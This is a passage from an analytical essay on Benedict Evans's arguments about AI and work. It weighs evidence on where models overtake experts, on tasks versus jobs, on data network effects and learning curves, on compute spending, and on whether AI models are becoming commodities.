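Software shows a similar trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI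 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ng had also measured tasks by how long they take a person, with a limit of one second.

A 50% success rate would be alarming in an employee. It matters less when a computer can test each attempt and discard the failures.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The few successes across all the agents included sound effects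 for a video game, logos, reports and interactive charts.

In 2025 AI could replace very few of these freelancers, but models have improved quickly since. In tests before their release in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Evans could fairly say that a logo or an electronic device is a task and not the whole of a designer's career, but that is a point about jobs and doesn't support his claim about expertise.

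### Does scoring explain the pattern?

Models do much worse when they have to judge what is good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning for such work because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A researcher who picks a new direction, for example, may not know for years whether it was a good one.

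All this fits Evans's condition. Models have overtaken most or all people at playing Go and writing proofs and programs, which have scores, but they lag behind people at making philosophical arguments and designing new tests, which don't.

The Remote Labor Index fits less well because people grade the work by hand. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists often weren't enough, since work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. But when graders compared two agents' work side by side, newer models generally did better than older ones.

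Part of the explanation may be that many of the failures in 2025 were easy to check for. The graders marked 36% of the agents' submissions as incomplete and 18% as having corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. An agent that opens its own files and rereads the brief can fix these problems without needing any taste. But the most common complaint, affecting 46% of submissions, was poor quality, which is much harder to check automatically.

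Each project also came with a clear brief, so somebody had already decided what was wanted. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear. Graders needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge whether the work met the brief, a small fraction of the time the work took. Someone choosing a new research direction, much like the intern with the photos, first has to decide what is worth looking for.

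Scoring therefore explains fairly well where AI overtook experts first, but it is a poorer guide to where AI will stop, since newer models were also getting better at the freelance projects, which only people could grade. Evans's "might never" looks too strong for the intern, though AI is taking longer to match her than it took to match the mathematicians.

### Is it a task or a job?

Evans's current view of employment starts from the difference between a task and a job. In a 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he argues that people should ask whether their work is a task or a job, rather than what percentage of it AI can do. A task has a definite output, such as a spreadsheet or a specification. On his slides, Evans associates implicit knowledge, opinion, taste and ideas with a job.

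Automation can eliminate a job that consists of a single task. After Otis launched an automatic elevator in 1950, buttons replaced American elevator attendants. More often, Evans says, it changes the job. Spreadsheets took over the arithmetic that accountants used to do, but the number of accountants went up.

In his 2023 essay, Evans explains how that can happen. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Evans applies this to offices. A clerk with a typewriter and carbon paper could produce more than ten times as much as a clerk with a pen, and employers hired far more clerks.

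If each worker produces ten times as much, employment rises only if customers want more than ten times the output. Businesses wanted vastly more paperwork once it was cheap, but it is much less clear that anyone wants ten times as many conversations with a call centre.

Evans also assumes that a person remains necessary. He writes that the machine lets someone do ten times the work, "but you need the person", and his main reason is that models make mistakes. He allows that an error-free system that could do anything people do would be different, but considers this too speculative to analyse. His 2026 test undermines that reply, because where verification is scalable, a company doesn't need a person to catch mistakes even if the model still makes them. This can happen one task at a time, without a system that can do everything.

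Mazeika and colleagues also argue that when electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could retrain for jobs a calculator couldn't do, but a model with general skills might be able to do the new jobs too. Evans's history of clerks and accountants doesn't include a machine like that.

Call centres, the setting for Evans's example of angry callers, show how hard it is to tell a task from a job. Outsourcing provides about 2 million jobs in the Philippines and 8% of the country's economic output. On a May 2026 slide, Evans asks whether this work is "a job or a task" but doesn't answer. Much of it may be both. A computer can check whether a caller's new password works, but not whether an agent was right to bend the rules for a loyal customer.

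The same slide describes the industry as based on "skill/income arbitrage", meaning that companies can hire skilled people abroad for less than at home. This makes it more exposed to automation than accounting was. Spreadsheets let accountants sell more analysis to the same clients, but an outsourcing firm that competes on price may now have to compete with cheaper software.

In the 2023 essay Evans considers the objection that this wave of automation will move faster than earlier ones, and so hurt more. ChatGPT apparently had 100 million users after six months, a number PCs didn't reach until the early 1990s. He replies that companies will still need years to change how they work. New jobs have kept appearing for 200 years, and he sees no reason to think they won't this time, but he notes that they sometimes go to different people in different places. That is a particular concern for a country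 that earns 8% of its income from outsourcing.

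## Does AI make strong tech companies stronger?

When software takes over work from a call centre, some of the money that paid the staff goes to the software's supplier. In 2018 many people feared that the suppliers would be Google, Facebook and Amazon, because they had the most data and would therefore build the best models. Evans wrote his December essay in response to this fear.

The fear depends on a loop in which more data improves the product, a better product attracts more users, and those users supply more data. Suppose two firms launch map apps on the same day, and one happens to attract twice as many drivers. More phones report their speed to it, so it predicts traffic better and most new drivers choose it. A year later, it has four times as many drivers as its rival. If nothing interrupts the loop, the rival never catches up.

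"Well, sort of," Evans replied, and went looking for places where the loop might break.

### Who owns the data, and who needs it

Evans thought that a given set of data was useful for only one job, so he did not expect the loop to spread from one industry to another. Google would have "all of the Google data", and more of it would make Google "better at being Google".

A narrower fear remains, that the strongest firm in each industry, such as GE in engines or Vodafone in mobile networks, will become unbeatable. Evans replied that it is often unclear who owns the data and where it makes sense to pool it. If a factory with cameras over its production line keeps the footage and trains its own model, any advantage stays in the factory. But it may prefer to buy a model that a supplier has trained on other factories' footage, and let the supplier add the factory's footage to the pool. Then the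 advantage goes to the supplier, which may be a startup.

Evans also asked whether a product gets better with more data indefinitely or levels off. "It depends", he wrote, and gave three cases:

- Some data is unique to one firm. GE collects telemetry, the measurements its gas turbines and engines send back, and would not share it with Rolls-Royce even if Rolls-Royce could use it.
- Some data is worth pooling across customers. Any company with a call centre might want to know which callers sound angry, so a supplier that learns from many call centres can offer each of them a better product.
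- Sometimes the supplier does not need the next customer's data, because the product already works.

Evans gave the extreme example of a manufacturer of very large vehicles that had used machine learning to build a more accurate flat-tyre detector. Training it required many signals from flat and intact tyres, but anyone with tyres can collect those. He called the detector "a feature, not a moat". A moat is a lasting advantage that competitors cannot easily copy.

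Pooled data complicates Evans's argument. He concedes that it has network effects, meaning that the product becomes more valuable to each user as others use it, so the loop people feared can still occur there. His argument shows that Google need not win in call analysis, but it doesn't rule out that some company will.

### When more data stops helping

A learning curve makes the point about levelling off more precise. In many applications the error falls roughly like this:

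error = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, a sets the initial size of the errors, and b sets how quickly they shrink. The floor, c, is the error that no amount of data removes, perhaps because some recordings are too faint or people disagree about who sounds angry.

In a made-up example where c is 3% and each tenfold increase in data halves the rest of the error, b is about 0.3.

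| Training examples | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The loop weakens as both companies gather more data, even if the leader always has ten times as much as its rival. When the rival has 1,000 examples, the leader's error rate is 5% and the rival's is 7%, a difference customers may well notice. When the rival has 100,000, the gap is half a percentage point, and a lower price could easily outweigh it.

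Now let c be zero. The leader then makes half as many errors as its rival however much data they both collect. Whether this is decisive depends on how serious an error is. Few customers would care whether a system missed 0.5% or 0.25% of angry callers, but they would care if the errors were car crashes. The economists Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, call rare situations such as a dust storm on the road "edge cases". A self-driving system might reach 90% accuracy fairly quickly and need far more driving to reach 99.99%, but the car isn't safe enough to sell until it does. They conclude that one should measure learning by its value to the customer, not by a technical score.

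The floor also depends on the method. If a newcomer finds a method that lowers c to 2%, it gets an error of 3% from 100,000 examples. The incumbent cannot match that with its old method, however much data it has, but it can adopt the new method if it can find out what the newcomer is using.

### What Amazon learned from its own sales

Ten months before Evans's essay, *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) looked for the data loop inside Amazon. Amazon forecasts the sales of each product it stocks, up to a year ahead. It runs out of a product when the forecast is too low and has to sell off the surplus when the forecast is too high. The researchers compared five years of weekly forecasts with actual sales in 36 product lines.

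For electronics, they took a random sample of 6,079 products and counted the 30% of forecasts that missed by the largest percentage as big errors. They estimated how the chance of a big error changed as a product's sales history grew longer and as Amazon added products to its category. Because some products are always hard to predict, they gave each product its own baseline chance of a big error.

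A longer sales history improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. Adding more products barely helped, except in new lines with only a few thousand of them. Amazon's forecasters told the researchers that they did not train on all their data and often saw the growing volume of data as an engineering challenge. The theoretical part of the paper gives a limit on forecast errors with the same form as the learning curve above, a floor plus terms that shrink with more data. In its simplest version b is one half, so halving the error above the floor takes four times the data. If shopping habits change, old sales figures stop helping and the benefit of a long history runs out sooner.

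This is good evidence for Evans's point about levelling off, though it comes from one task. Bajari and colleagues warn that longer histories may look more useful than they are, because Amazon was improving its methods over the same years. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, another author worked there and the other two were contractors, and the finding that big data gives a big company little advantage suited Amazon. The study also compares Amazon only with itself, and a shop that has sold 300 kinds of headphones may still gain a lot from more data.

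The advantage a company gets from data also depends on whether one user's data improves the product for others. *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that learn either across users or within each user's own history. A smart thermostat learns mostly from its owner's history. It learns when the owner likes the house warm, which makes the owner reluctant to switch but doesn't improve the product for someone buying a first thermostat. As a result, Nest, which Google bought in 2014, faces plenty of competition. TikTok learns both from each user's history and across users, using preferences that nobody else has recorded, and is much harder to copy.

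*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with Evans's argument. They measured companies' investment in AI by counting employees with AI skills on their resumes. The resumes covered 64% of American employees by 2018, according to Fedyk's *AI, Firms, and Workers* (2024). Firms that invested grew faster in sales, employment and market value. Because fast-growing firms might hire more AI specialists anyway, the researchers also tested the result using firms' exposure to universities that produced AI graduates, and it held. The growth was concentrated among larger firms, and Babina and colleagues associate it with higher industry concentration.

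The machine learning of Evans's time seems to have made strong companies stronger, though perhaps not through data, since most of the growth came from new products. Large firms could also more easily afford specialists.

### Eight years of competition

Evans's forecast about data has held up well among the leading AI companies. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Neither company started with a search engine, shop or social network to collect data from. Several companies that had them did worse. Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026) that Meta had fallen behind the leading models for the time being, and that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had yet to catch up.

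Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, have also stayed close to the leading models. The best are months behind, as Sebastian Raschka describes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). In early December the highest-ranked open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Evans still thinks that the big companies' data advantage is an illusion, but for a completely different reason. In 2018 he argued that data was too specific to give a few companies everything. According to Farnam Street's summary, he now argues that language models need vast amounts of general text, which is easy to get. Each argument may be right about the technology of its day, but his conclusion deserves some suspicion because he has kept it after losing its main premise.

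Proprietary data, the records that companies keep to themselves, falls between these two kinds. Evans calls it "the dark matter of AI". A lab can sometimes buy such data, such as investment banks' spreadsheets, or pay people to produce it, but he points out that its large rivals can do the same. In August 2026 Google bought data from Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, and the newsletter Stratechery (2026) wrote that "maybe data finally is oil", echoing a slogan Evans had objected to eight years earlier.

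### The cost of computing

The December essay doesn't mention the cost of computing power. That cost hardly matters for a flat-tyre detector, but it was already rising for the largest models. *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, showed that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012.

The strong companies' advantage is money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025. According to Evans's slides, by May 2026 they planned to spend $700 billion that year, compared with about $300 billion for the global telecoms industry. They can pay for much of this from their existing businesses, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do.

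The new labs also rent computing from the old companies. Evans (2026), in *22 February 2026*, cites a report that Anthropic expected to pay its cloud providers $100 billion for training and $80 billion for running its models by 2029, plus about a tenth of some revenue. OpenAI was telling investors that it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. When Google loses a customer to Anthropic, it may still earn money from renting computing to Anthropic.

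In May 2025 Evans told a conference in London that access to capital was the leading labs' only moat (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). By February 2026 he doubted that capital was a moat at all, and suggested that the spending might buy only "a seat at the table". He compared AI with chip manufacturing, where the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years. This rise in cost, known as Rock's Law, helped reduce the number of companies at the cutting edge from dozens to one, TSMC in Taiwan. An industry can therefore become very concentrated without any data loop or network effect, because almost no company can afford to compete.

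His 2018 essay also assumed that researchers publish "pretty much all" of the basic science as soon as they produce it, which was a fair description then. OpenAI's first GPT paper named the collection of books used to train the model and described the network. Five years later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition as one reason.

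But secrecy has not stopped the ideas from spreading. Evans wrote in *Ways to think about token pricing* in July 2026 that all the leading labs use "mostly the same science and mostly the same training data". Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's company had both returned to the leaderboards within the previous six months. People who change employers probably take much of the knowledge with them. A startup also no longer needs the papers, since it can rent a finished model.

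Labs now withhold models as well as methods. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Public leaderboards cannot show how far apart the labs' unreleased models are. If a lab's internal models speed up its research, it would have a new version of the loop, in which a better model helps build the next one without needing users. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, consider it highly implausible that a lab could escape its competitors this way. Evans's argument that no known mechanism would give one lab a permanent lead rests on comparing released models.

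### Are models commodities?

A commodity is a product that buyers get from the cheapest seller because they see no difference between sellers. In his May 2026 slides, Evans provisionally argues that AI models are commodities without network effects, that they will become infrastructure, and that innovation will move to the products built on them.

Evans argues that about half a dozen organisations make leading models and that they overtake each other every few weeks. Developers had to write for Microsoft's Windows because it had the users, and users had to buy it because it had the software, but nobody has to use ChatGPT just because others do. An app's customers don't know which model it runs on, just as Snap's users don't care whose cloud it uses.

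Evans's favourite comparison is with mobile networks. Data traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years and the industry takes in a trillion dollars a year, but its share prices have stayed flat because other companies built the services people use on their phones. Even TSMC, with almost no competition at the cutting edge, earned $53 billion in 2025, less than half of Apple's profit. Evans admits that analogies like these predict nothing, but he uses them to show that a technology can change the world without making its suppliers rich.

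Ben Thompson makes the opposing case in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026). He thinks models were becoming interchangeable when people mainly used them to chat, but that agents have changed this. An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that directs it. To fix a program, for example, the harness gives the model the code, runs the model's revised version, and sends back any error messages until the program works. Thompson argues that a model and harness perform best when one company develops them together, and that profits go to companies that integrate parts of a product that others can't easily separate. Apple earns most of the profit in smartphones this way, by making both the phone and its software.

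His main evidence is Microsoft, which had planned to treat models as interchangeable. In March 2026 it launched Copilot Cowork, essentially a version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork for large companies. Microsoft sells it in a bundle that costs $99 per user per month, twice the price of its previous top offering. Microsoft cannot swap another company's model into this product, as it could with its earlier chatbot.

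That retreat is telling, but Microsoft made it for only one product and could reverse it. The blogger benn, in *Your agent will be your undoing*, objects that building a model takes billions of dollars while building an agent takes "a computer and a few days". He also cites research from Meta in which changing only the harness produced a sixfold difference in performance on the same test. These points support Thompson's view that the harness matters, but undermine his view that the labs will own it. In August, Stratechery itself covered a report that the payments company Stripe was buying OpenRouter, which directs requests to different companies' models. Stripe would have little reason to buy it if it expected customers to stay with one lab.

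The labs' revenue doesn't settle the argument. They reportedly earned gross margins of 40% to 50% on running models in mid-2026, but that excludes the cost of training the next models, which Evans put at far more than revenue. He also attributes the high prices to a shortage of computing power, which Thompson expects to continue because of demand from agents. If prices stay high after the new data centres open, Evans's thesis will be hard to defend.

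Narayanan and Kapur accept Evans's account of models but expect the labs to escape the price competition it implies. When sellers offer the same thing, they undercut one another until the price is barely above the cost of serving one more request. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that at a 5% profit margin, recovering $4–8 trillion of investment over five years would take $16–32 trillion in revenue every year, and the upper figure is a quarter of the world economy. So the labs have to sell something that customers can't easily replace. One of their examples is "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired", an agent that works with every team in a company and picks up knowledge that nobody has written down.

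Such an agent would learn from a single customer, as the thermostat does. Evans makes the same distinction when he says that a chatbot's memory of its user is "stickiness, not a network effect". That stickiness could let a lab charge its existing customers a great deal, but a company choosing its first agent could still pick another lab's.
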